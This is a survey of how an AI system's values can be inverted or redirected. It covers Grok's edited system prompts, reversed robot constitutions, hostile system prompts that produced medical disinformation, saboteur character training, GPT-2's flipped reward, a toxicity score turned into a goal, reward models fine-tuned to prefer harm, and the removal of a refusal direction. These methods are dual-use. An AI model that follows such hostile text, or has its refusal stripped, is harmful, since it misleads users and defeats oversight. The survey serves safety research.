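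In the preprint's server proposal, a robot that failed to authenticate its rules would stop working, but in the 2018 version it would carry on without explicit ethics. An attacker could then remove the robot's ethics just by blocking the connection, although inverting them would take more work. Shutting the robot down avoids this problem, but it would be a poor choice for a car on a motorway.

Despite his doubts, Winfield (2018) says engineers must design every robot to minimise ethical harms, which would make it implicitly ethical. He also still values explicitly ethical robots as laboratory experiments on whether a computer can model moral behaviour.

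### Whether anyone should build moral machines

The Andersons think machines will act on their own in ways that matter ethically whatever philosophers decide, so someone should give the machines ethical principles. There are too few human carers, and the Andersons would rather an elderly person at home had help from an ethical robot than no help. They would not let a machine act alone where experts disagree about what is right. They also hope machines can behave more ethically than people, who evolved to favour themselves and their own group.

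Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, makes the same kind of comparison for war. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect, and troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat them. A robot need not be angry or afraid, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin expects such robots to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly.

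Arkin lists revenge, looting and the desire for power among the reasons people kill civilians, and calls such thinking alien to AI. But the shell-game helper was aggressive without any of these motives, so their absence is reassuring only for a robot that works as intended. Arkin's comparison also leaves out scale. One alteration could affect every robot that runs the same software, whereas the soldiers in an army do not all turn cruel at once. Cave and colleagues make this point about mistakes, arguing that a small fault in a system used worldwide can add up to a very serious one.

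Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that moral machines have these benefits. They examine six common reasons for building them and reject them all. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades and lift doors have sensors, and nobody thinks either machine needs to reason about ethics. Even life-and-death work may not require ethical reasoning. They describe Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to a human operator. They want engineers to build "safe robots" and governments to place a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

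They do not discuss inverting a robot's values, but their conclusion would strengthen the case against building explicit ethics into robots. If ethical reasoning adds no useful function to a robot, even a small risk of misuse is reason enough to leave it out.

People want more from a carer than safety. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a patient who is very weak but of sound mind and decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her, which breaks no safety rule but arguably wrongs her. The example is a convincing reply to the idea that safe robots are enough. It also illustrates the dual-use problem, because a robot that could respect her decision would have to understand how weak she is and how much she depends on it. In 2019, Winfield called the moratorium premature because commercial development had not begun.

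Rosas thinks designers will eventually lose the option of leaving ethics out. A machine that can learn about any subject will learn what hurts people, even if nobody sets out to teach it. He considers it unwise to build such a machine without also teaching it that harm is bad. If designers blocked it from learning moral rules, he expects that it would avoid harm to itself and disregard harm to others. Language models already resemble this machine in one respect, since they learn a lot about people in pre-training, before anyone trains them to refuse harmful requests. Withholding the safety training would leave that knowledge in place. For these systems, the dual-use argument is therefore a weak reason to leave ethics out, though it is a better reason for developers to be careful about how they add it.

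## What happens when a machine's values are written as text that can be edited?

Developers now often write a machine's values in plain English and leave a language model to apply them. If the care assistant ran on such a model, its evaluation function might be the sentence "Choose the lunch that is best for the resident." Changing "best" to "worst" would invert the assistant, and changing "the resident" to "the home's budget" would redirect it. Neither change requires any skill beyond typing. A formula with its sign flipped will produce the inverted result, but a language model has also learned values in training and might refuse to pick the worst lunch. If someone deleted the sentence, the assistant would have only those learned values to guide it.

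### Where the text acts

A chatbot company usually starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't normally see. A robot's developers can do the same with a constitution, a list of rules for safe behaviour. Some classifiers, the models that sort messages into allowed and forbidden, take a written content policy along with each message. Developers also use written principles during training to produce or grade example answers, and the effects of that training are stored in the finished model's weights.

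| Text | When it acts | Who can edit it | What a reversed text would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | At every reply | The company that runs the chatbot, or a developer building on its model | The next reply, if the model goes along with it |
| Robot constitution | Whenever the robot checks an instruction | The manufacturer or operator | The check would pass dangerous instructions and block safe ones |
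| Classifier policy | Whenever the classifier sorts a message | The developer who runs the classifier | Harmful messages would get through and harmless ones would not |
| Training principles | Only during training | The model's developer, or anyone training their own copy | Nothing until the next round of training, then the weights |

Like the shell-game robot's Ethical Layer, system prompts, robot constitutions and classifier policies are separate from the rest of the system and easy to inspect, and changes to them take effect immediately.

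### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that publicly answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one question came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, and that the behavior lasted a few hours. xAI, quoted by Gizmodo, said that someone, whom it did not name, had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

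xAI reversed the change. It admitted that somebody had got around its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and promised more checks on its employees. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily. This was not the first such explanation, since The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

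In July, Grok produced hateful posts without anyone having to break the rules. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update restored instructions that xAI had already retired, and they stayed in use for 16 hours, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. They told Grok to reply "just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* recounts. It also called itself "MechaHitler". By about 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day, when the 16 hours ended, Grok was condemning Nazism "unequivocally", PolitiFact found. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

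The May change was redirection, because it made Grok serve somebody's political message instead of the person asking. The July change was closer to removal. xAI said the instructions had left Grok susceptible to users' extremist views, and Musk called it "too compliant to user prompts". The quoted instructions don't mention Hitler or Jews. Vanderelst and Winfield could have calculated what their minus sign would do before they ran the robot, but it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated what the July instructions would do.

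xAI and its owner also gave different accounts of the cause. The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech. But on 12 July Musk posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduces the post. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, took a view similar to Musk's in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He pointed out that developers first train such models on unfiltered online data, and thought the new instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it.

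It seems likely that both accounts are partly right, and that the instructions triggered behaviour that training had made possible. The same few lines might have made a different model rude at worst.

### Constitutions for robots

Roboticists used to dismiss Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as unusable. One objection from 2009 was that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" This is easy with a robot controlled by a language model, because its developers can put the laws at the start of the prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested how well this works.

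They also had AI models write new rules. One model took a photograph of an ordinary room and suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it to the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that room, along with a rule to prevent the bad ones, for example that the robot should never point a running chainsaw at a living being. Software combined thousands of these rules into constitutions and repeatedly amended them by looking for cases where a rule would go wrong.

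In the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether particular instructions violated its constitution, and its score was how often its answers matched human judgments of what was undesirable. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used the same method with dilemmas based on 824 works of science fiction and popular science. It had only three human raters, and its main results cover only 189 answers on which they all agreed.

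Both papers include an "adversary" condition, in which the prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still strictly obey any constitution it had.

| Constitution | Robot and injury test: normal | Robot and injury test: adversary | Science-fiction test: normal | Science-fiction test: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
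| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Without a constitution, a short passage of text was enough to invert the model's judgment. On the science-fiction test, the model scored 23.3%, where reversing every one of its normal answers would have scored 20.6%. The inversion was less complete on the other test, where a perfect reversal would have scored 16.4%. But the model was only labelling actions as good or bad, and the prompt presented the exercise as research. The model might have resisted more if asked to carry out the bad actions, which would be more serious.

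Detailed rules largely prevented the inversion. According to both papers, this is because a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" needs no judgment about what is good, whereas the model has to decide what a vague rule means. "Do what's best for humanity" scored 91.0% on the science-fiction test in normal conditions and 44.4% in the adversary condition. The comparison with no constitution is a little unfair, because a model without rules can't say whether an action violates them. The researchers had to ask it whether the action was desirable, which is more ambiguous and easier for the adversary prompt to corrupt. The 128-rule constitution is also impractical because it has about 309,000 characters, the length of a short novel.

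These experiments reversed the model's values and kept the rules good. Neither paper's main results include the opposite case, where a model with good values is given reversed rules. If detailed good rules can control a model with reversed values, detailed bad rules might control a model with good values. But safety training presumably makes a model more reluctant to follow harmful rules than helpful ones, so the two cases may not be symmetrical.

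The closest thing to a hostile text in the experiments was a one-line constitution called "No Rules". In one test, a second copy of the model checked seven dangerous commands, such as hitting a pedestrian, that an earlier attack had extracted from a model driving a car. The checker caught all seven when given safety reminders and no constitution, but only one when given the same reminders with "No Rules" as its constitution. With "No Rules", it had to say whether each command broke its constitution, and almost nothing can break an empty one. The model could still recognise a dangerous command, but it had no reason to use that ability to answer the question.

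Sermanet and colleagues consider editable rules an advantage, because a hospital and a factory need different ones and people can review them before use. They recognize that someone could alter the rules maliciously, and suggest regularly comparing a hash of the robot's constitution with that of the official version on a trusted server. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit changes it. This check would catch a change to one robot's constitution but miss an insider's change to the official version, which is roughly what happened to Grok in May. Sermanet and colleagues also propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body, but they did not build the full system.

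### A classifier that enforces any policy

Developers train a conventional safety classifier by labeling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to imitate the labels without ever receiving a written policy. To invert it, someone would have to swap the labels and train it again, or reverse its verdicts in the software that uses them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead take a written policy along with a message and reason about whether the message breaks the policy. A gaming forum could use one policy to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use another to find fake reviews. OpenAI says developers can apply any policy, including ones they write themselves.

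If a developer swapped "allowed" and "forbidden" in a policy against threats and the model complied, the filter would let threats through and block ordinary messages. It seems more likely that someone would abuse the model by giving it a different target. A government could write a policy that forbids criticism of officials, and the model would be doing the job it was designed for by enforcing it. OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), includes no test of a reversed or hostile policy, so it is unclear whether the model's training would ever make it refuse to apply one.

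A bad policy can still do only limited damage through this model, because the model only labels messages and the developer decides what to do with the labels. The model also makes many mistakes, and a censor would face the same errors as a conscientious moderator. When OpenAI gave the larger version several policies at once, it got all of them right for 46.3% of the test messages, slightly better than the 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 reasoning model.

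Someone who cannot edit the policy might still try to override it from inside a message. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbade a phrase unless the user met a secret condition, and the user's message tried to make the model say it. The larger model withheld the phrase 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. The test used the models for chat, which OpenAI does not recommend, so the figures don't show how often a forum user could get the classifier to ignore its policy. They do suggest that restricting who can edit the policy does not fully protect it.

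### When the text contradicts the training

Developers who build on a language model can usually write its system prompt, so they can test whether its safety training withstands hostile instructions. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, instructed five models through their system prompts to give false answers to health questions in a convincing scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20 answers.

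A patient who asked one of these health chatbots an honest question would have been dealing with something very like an inverted machine, because it used medical knowledge to make the wrong answer sound right. The developer had asked for this, though, and deleting the instructions would presumably have restored the original behaviour. In simulations with frontier models in 2026, Anthropic distinguishes "harmful compliance", in which a model follows a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which a model pursues its own motivation against its user's instructions. The chatbots were an example of harmful compliance.

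Later models vary widely. HumaneBench, a test from the organisation Building Humane Technology, covers 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. According to Built In, the testers ran 15 models through the scenarios, telling them in some runs to prioritise eight humane principles and in others to disregard them. ForkLog reported that in the November 2025 results, all 15 behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful after a simple prompt to ignore human interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well.

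In late November 2025, much of the team that ran the health study tested six consumer chatbots, this time with 90 prompts from an ordinary user's position. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial vulnerabilities. This is encouraging for ChatGPT and Claude, but it doesn't show that they would also resist a hostile system prompt. A consumer product may have filters around the model, and its users can't rewrite the company's instructions.

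Models that give way may still understand what they are doing. *ManagerBench* (2025) asked models to act as a manager choosing between an operational goal and avoiding harm. The models rated the harmfulness of each option much as people did, yet many consistently chose the harmful one, and a simple "nudging" prompt exposed how fragile their good behaviour was. They still recognised harm, as the aggressive robot did, and erred only in how much weight they gave it.

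These results suggest that training can make a model resist hostile text, but many developers had not managed it by late 2025. The best-performing models came from only two companies. Nearly all these tests also used fixed prompts, while a determined attacker would try another wording.

### Text that shapes training

Written principles can also influence a model without being present when it answers. For *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each and used them to train three small open-weight models. One constitution described an assistant devoted to humanity's flourishing, another a loving assistant, and another a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. A teacher model answered questions in character, and training pushed the student model towards those answers and away from its own. The student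 then wrote about itself and talked to itself in character to produce more training material.

The same method worked with opposite constitutions. The benevolent ones made the models less inclined to act arrogantly, while the saboteur constitution made them more argumentative and less remorseful. The saboteur version of Llama 3.1 8B also fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed. Some of the drop may be deliberate sabotage rather than lost competence, because the saboteur constitution called for plausible but misleading answers.

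Maiya and colleagues then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves. Models given their character only by a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant, while those trained into it mostly stayed in character. Training is therefore a more durable way than prompting to give a model values, whether good or bad. Someone who finds a hostile system prompt can delete it, as xAI did within hours, but deleting the saboteur constitution would not change a model already trained on it. Repairing that model would take more training or an earlier copy of the weights.

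Large companies use both kinds of text. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, and trains its models to follow it. Editing the published document therefore doesn't change a model until OpenAI uses the new version in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the core of the Model Spec as a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An edit like the one to Grok in May would break that promise, but the promise doesn't prevent an employee from making one.

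Even a small error in the text used for training could do lasting damage. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude consisted largely of instructions for comparing two answers, which Maiya and colleagues summarise as "Choose the response which is more...". If "more" were changed to "less", a model grading answers by such a principle would prefer the worse one, so training would reward worse answers. Correcting the word afterwards would not undo that training.

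## What happens when a reward has the wrong sign?

In 2019, OpenAI was using human feedback to adjust GPT-2, an early language model, when a change to the training code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The finished model wrote fluent text of the kind that OpenAI had asked its raters to score lowest.

### The 2019 accident

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue short book excerpts by roughly one sentence. Paid raters picked the most positive and happy continuation from each set of four. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. When the reward had the correct sign, raters preferred text from a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's text 88% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human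 preferences* (2019).

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful, so the reward model learned to give such text very low scores. Then a code reorganisation introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. GPT-2 soon wrote only explicit text, even when the excerpt it started from was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output". A commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, objected that it was nowhere near maximally bad. Both are right in a way, because the output was the worst only on the scale the model was trained on, which ran from happy text to offensive text. The bottom of the scale would be much worse in a model that gave medical advice.

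The published account is one paragraph long and has no sample text or measurements. It is a first-hand report of an accident, so the explanation of what happened is based mostly on the mathematics of the training method.

### Why the text stayed readable

The reward in these experiments had two parts. One was the reward model's score, r. The other was a KL penalty, which cost the model points for drifting away from the way the original GPT-2 wrote. For a text y, the total was

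R(y) = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / ρ(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes the text y, ρ(y) is the probability that the original model would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a sentence 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 1 the sentence loses about 3 points.

The penalty is necessary because reward models are unreliable on nonsense. Without it, training produces meaningless text that scores well. One model the team trained without the penalty continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with "easily easily easily!"

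Each part of the reward can have the right or the wrong sign:

| Sign of the reward model's score | Sign of the drift term | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | Minus | Happy, readable text, as intended |
| Plus | Plus | Happy-sounding gibberish |
| Minus | Plus | Gibberish |
| Minus | Minus | Readable text that raters dislike |

If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the whole reward, it becomes −r + β × log(π/ρ). The model is then rewarded for writing things the original model would not have written. There is nearly always a less likely string of words to try, so the model can keep increasing its reward, and it soon stops producing recognisable language. This is presumably why Ziegler and colleagues say that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text.

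The 2019 bug also flipped the penalty's own sign. Because the penalty was flipped twice, it still worked as intended, but the score was flipped only once. Training therefore pushed GPT-2 towards the lowest-scoring text, while the penalty kept that text readable.

OpenAI never published the faulty code, so nobody outside the company knows how one bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, suggests that somebody deleted a minus sign in code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. This fits the published description but is still a guess.

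The double flip has the same effect as reversing only the reward model's score. In the 2019 code, the KL penalty was part of the reward, so producing this effect took two sign changes. Today it might take only one. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the public training code open-instruct applies its penalty separately from the reward, so a flipped reward would leave the penalty intact and the text readable. The lecture also says that many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. A long training run with a reversed reward and no penalty would probably end in gibberish, though a short one might stop before then.

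### How far a reversed reward can take a model

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best model that training with a KL penalty can reach:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's new probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a base model answers a certain question harmfully 10% of the time. The reward is +1 for the harmless answer and −1 for the harmful one, and β is 1.

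| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 10% |
| Correct reward, before rescaling | 0.9 × e^1 = 2.446 | 0.1 × e^(−1) = 0.037 |
| Correct reward, final probability | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Negated reward, before rescaling | 0.9 × e^(−1) = 0.331 | 0.1 × e^1 = 0.272 |
| Negated reward, final probability | 54.9% | 45.1% |

Correct training cuts the share of harmful answers from 10% to about 1.5%, and the negated reward raises it to about 45%. The two changes are equal in odds, although the second is much larger in percentage points. The base model gives 9 harmless answers for every harmful one. Correct training multiplies that 9 by e², or about 7.4, and the negated reward divides it by the same amount. A larger reward or a weaker penalty would move both results further from 10%.

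The formula also explains why the 2019 model stayed fluent. If two texts have the same score, training multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. An explicit sentence with garbled grammar stays as rare, relative to a well-formed one with the same score, as it was in the original GPT-2. A text that the base model would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. A reversed reward can therefore only bring out material that the model picked up in pre-training, which for GPT-2 meant millions of web pages.

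In the toy case, more than half the answers are still harmless, whereas GPT-2 ended up writing only explicit text. This is probably because the two cases allow different amounts of drift. The team measured drift as the average value of the logarithm in the penalty, in units called nats. In their published runs on happy text, they adjusted β to let the model drift by 10 nats. That is enough for a model to write only a kind of text that it used to produce once in 22,000 attempts. The reversed toy model has drifted by only 0.4 nats. If the faulty run had a setting like the published ones, the penalty was weak enough to let GPT-2 write only explicit text.

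Real training does not quite reach the optimum in the formula. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million practice texts, though more training largely closed it.

### Why nobody stopped the training

The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to halt production, could have prevented it by letting any rater stop the training run.

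This suggests that raters were seeing the explicit text as the model produced it but had no way to report the problem. They had to choose the best of four continuations, even if all four were explicit. OpenAI says that in runs where raters worked during training, a text typically came back with a rating in about 30 minutes, so people could have noticed the problem long before morning.

Jai and Writer think the raters made things worse, because each time they marked down an explicit text, they gave the reward model better information about what people disliked, and the faulty code used that information to produce more explicit text. This would be true if the team was retraining the reward model during the run, as it did in some experiments. The paper does not specify whether this run was one of them.

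Automatic monitoring might not have helped much, because the number the code was maximising presumably went up, as it would in a normal run. Anyone who read a few samples would have known at once that something was wrong.

### A toxicity penalty used as a goal

The GPT-2 team reversed its reward by mistake, but a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, later reversed its own on purpose. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland had invited the company to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its researchers admitted that the thought "had never previously struck" them, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

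The company's software proposed new molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. To prepare for the talk, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some new ones that it rated as more toxic than known chemical weapons.

As in the shell-game experiment, the people who inverted the score owned the code and knew where to find the score in it. The company had included toxicity in the score to avoid harming patients. The exercise would have been much harder with software that only looked for molecules that act on a disease, because it would have had no toxicity score to reverse.

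Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so Stańczak and Niazi (2026) argue in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* that the exercise proved how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that these particular molecules are toxic. That seems right, partly because any search for high scores tends to find things that the scoring overrates. Some of the 40,000 may be less toxic than predicted, but a malicious user would need only one that works. King's College London reports the researchers' warning that many companies will synthesise molecules to order, with few checks on what they make.

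### Training a reward model to prefer harm

A reward model can learn the wrong preferences, which can reverse the reward even if nobody edits a formula. This could affect more than one developer, since many train their own systems with reward models that others have published.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how much training it takes to invert a reward model. They used two leading open-weight reward models, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen, already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. In one pair, a 27-year-old with credit-card debt asks what to do first in a new job. The sound answer is to claim the employer's full pension contribution, and the harmful one is to put that off.

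Puri and Prakash then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, including law, sport, relationships and computer security. A different AI model had written the test pairs, so the reward models could not succeed just by recognising the style of the training answers. They also trained ordinary language models on the same 1,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful answer.

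| Model | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama language model, trained on the harmful answers only | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama language model, trained on both answers | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen language model, trained on the harmful answers only | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
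| Qwen language model, trained on both answers | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |

The paper gives two figures for the Llama reward model after financial training, 97.6% and 95.5%. The first is probably correct, because the results for the eight subjects average 97.6%. The preference for harm was weakest on relationships, where the medically trained Llama model chose the harmful answer 55% of the time.

RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, would hardly have revealed the change. The Llama model's score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both versions still beat the unaltered Qwen model, which scored 77.9, so a developer choosing on this benchmark alone would have picked either inverted model over Qwen.

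To find out whether any narrow training would have this effect, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one counted as better. This copy then favoured the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, so most of the effect came from the content of the harmful pairs. The 9.5% may come from a flaw in the control, because the polite answers were also longer and vaguer, and vague reassurance was common among the harmful test answers.

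Reward models seem easier to invert than language models, but the comparison is less clear-cut because the two were tested differently. A reward model gives scores, so its output is its preference. For the language models, Puri and Prakash had to compare how probable each answer was, word for word, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. When the language models wrote their own answers to open-ended questions, those trained on both answers gave no misaligned ones in 800 attempts, and those trained only on the harmful answers did so 1.2% to 8% of the time.

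### How the preference turned around

A reward model processes a question and an answer and produces a long list of activations at the last word. This list has a direction, like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The model compares it with a fixed direction of its own. The score is positive if the angle between them is less than 90° and negative if it is more.

In the original Llama reward model, the angle averaged 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Given the lengths Puri and Prakash report, these angles correspond to average scores of about +30 and −7. Fine-tuning then changed the angles in two stages.

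In the first, called compression, both kinds of answer moved close to 90° and to each other. This also happened in the politeness control, where the gap shrank from 14.9° to 1.2° but sound answers still ranked higher. The harmful runs looked similar after 10 of their 63 training steps, when the gap had shrunk by about 70% and sound answers still ranked higher.

The harmful answers then rotated past the sound ones by 1.0° to 1.4°. After financial training, the average scores were about +2.8 for harmful answers and −0.8 for sound ones. The direction that defines the scale barely moved, so training had changed where the answers fell on the scale rather than reversing the scale itself.

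Puri and Prakash think compression makes the reversal easier because a small rotation is then enough. They have not proved that compression is necessary, and suggest testing this by training a model on harmful pairs while forcing it to keep the original gap.

The inverted model's preference for harm is about a tenth as strong as its old preference for sound answers, but this may not limit the damage, because developers often rescale rewards before using them. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted theirs to a standard spread, and the same adjustment here would greatly widen the small gap in reward.

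The models also learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, the inverted Llama models lost 6.6 and 11.0 points but still mostly chose the safe answer. On pairs written for open-ended questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, they preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of cases. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, and both reward models came from the same laboratory. Most importantly, nobody used the inverted reward models to train a language model, so the worry that they would produce a harmful chatbot is reasonable but untested.

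### Which errors would reach users

A sign error that affects everything is easy to catch, because anyone who reads a sample of the output will notice gibberish or, as with GPT-2, fluent abuse in reply to ordinary requests. OpenAI lost a night's training and released nothing. A simple precaution is to run a few good and bad answers through the complete training code and check which ones it makes more likely. Testing the reward model alone would not have caught the 2019 bug if the mistake was in the code that used its scores.

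An error confined to one subject is harder to find because the model behaves normally until somebody asks about that subject. Developers would need to test the right topics, and Puri and Prakash found that an overall benchmark score is a poor substitute for such tests.

The reward can also have the wrong sign for individual answers. Many training methods generate several answers to the same question and compare each one's reward with the average. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. Suppose four answers score 5, 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. If the second answer should have scored 2, the correct average would have been 2.5, so training made that answer more likely when it should have made it less likely.

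In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that rewards with the wrong sign often explain why a model's measured reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Their method gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would move the answer's reward to the other side of the average. It beat the alternatives in most of their tests. It would not protect against a reward model that was confidently wrong about everything, because small changes to that model would not move rewards across the average.

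A bad reward can also go unnoticed because test scores still rise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics. Training with correct rewards raised its score on a standard set of problems by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even rewarding incorrect answers improved this model's results, but eventually made a Llama model worse.

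One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Almost any training might then have helped it produce answers it already knew. The random rewards did little for the same model on newer problems, though researchers still disagree about this explanation. A developer who had accidentally reversed the reward might still have seen the score rise and concluded that training was going well.

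Errors that people enjoy are the most likely to get through testing. The GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025 was trained on a faulty reward, though no one had flipped its sign. Lambert explains that a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overpowered the main rewards. The model did well on benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

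*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* discusses whether people would catch a reversed goal in a much more capable system. "Hyperexistential" refers to outcomes worse than extinction. One commenter guessed that the chance of such an outcome was below one in a million for a system that learns everything from a reversed reward, because it would probably fail to learn at all and its developers would switch it off. Another lowered their guess from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. One participant thought that checking code more carefully before running it would be an easy remedy.

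The more sceptical commenter thought such a bug was possible in a system that was already very capable when its developers gave it a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Developers now build language models in roughly that order, adding the reward after pre-training, as they did for GPT-2.

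## What is lost when a model's refusal is removed?

After pre-training, developers use rewards to teach a chatbot, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, researchers found that they could switch off most of this refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, without any further training, by erasing a single direction in each model's activations. This made safety training look very fragile. It was less clear whether the altered models had lost only the habit of refusing or also the ability to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

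### A concept as a direction

A language model's activations for each word are like the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the model processes two kinds of text differently, the points for one kind tend to lie to one side of the points for the other. The arrow between the centres of the two groups gives a direction, and researchers have found such directions for truth, humour and sentiment.

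Researchers find a direction for refusal by running the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaging its internal activations for each set, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. The requests cover many subjects, but averaging cancels most of the differences between subjects, so the result mainly reflects what sets the harmful requests apart as a group.

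We can draw this in two dimensions on squared paper. Suppose the harmless requests average at the point (1, 2) and the harmful ones at (4, 6). The arrow from the first point to the second goes three squares across and four up, so it is five squares long. Dividing it by five gives r = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one in the same direction.

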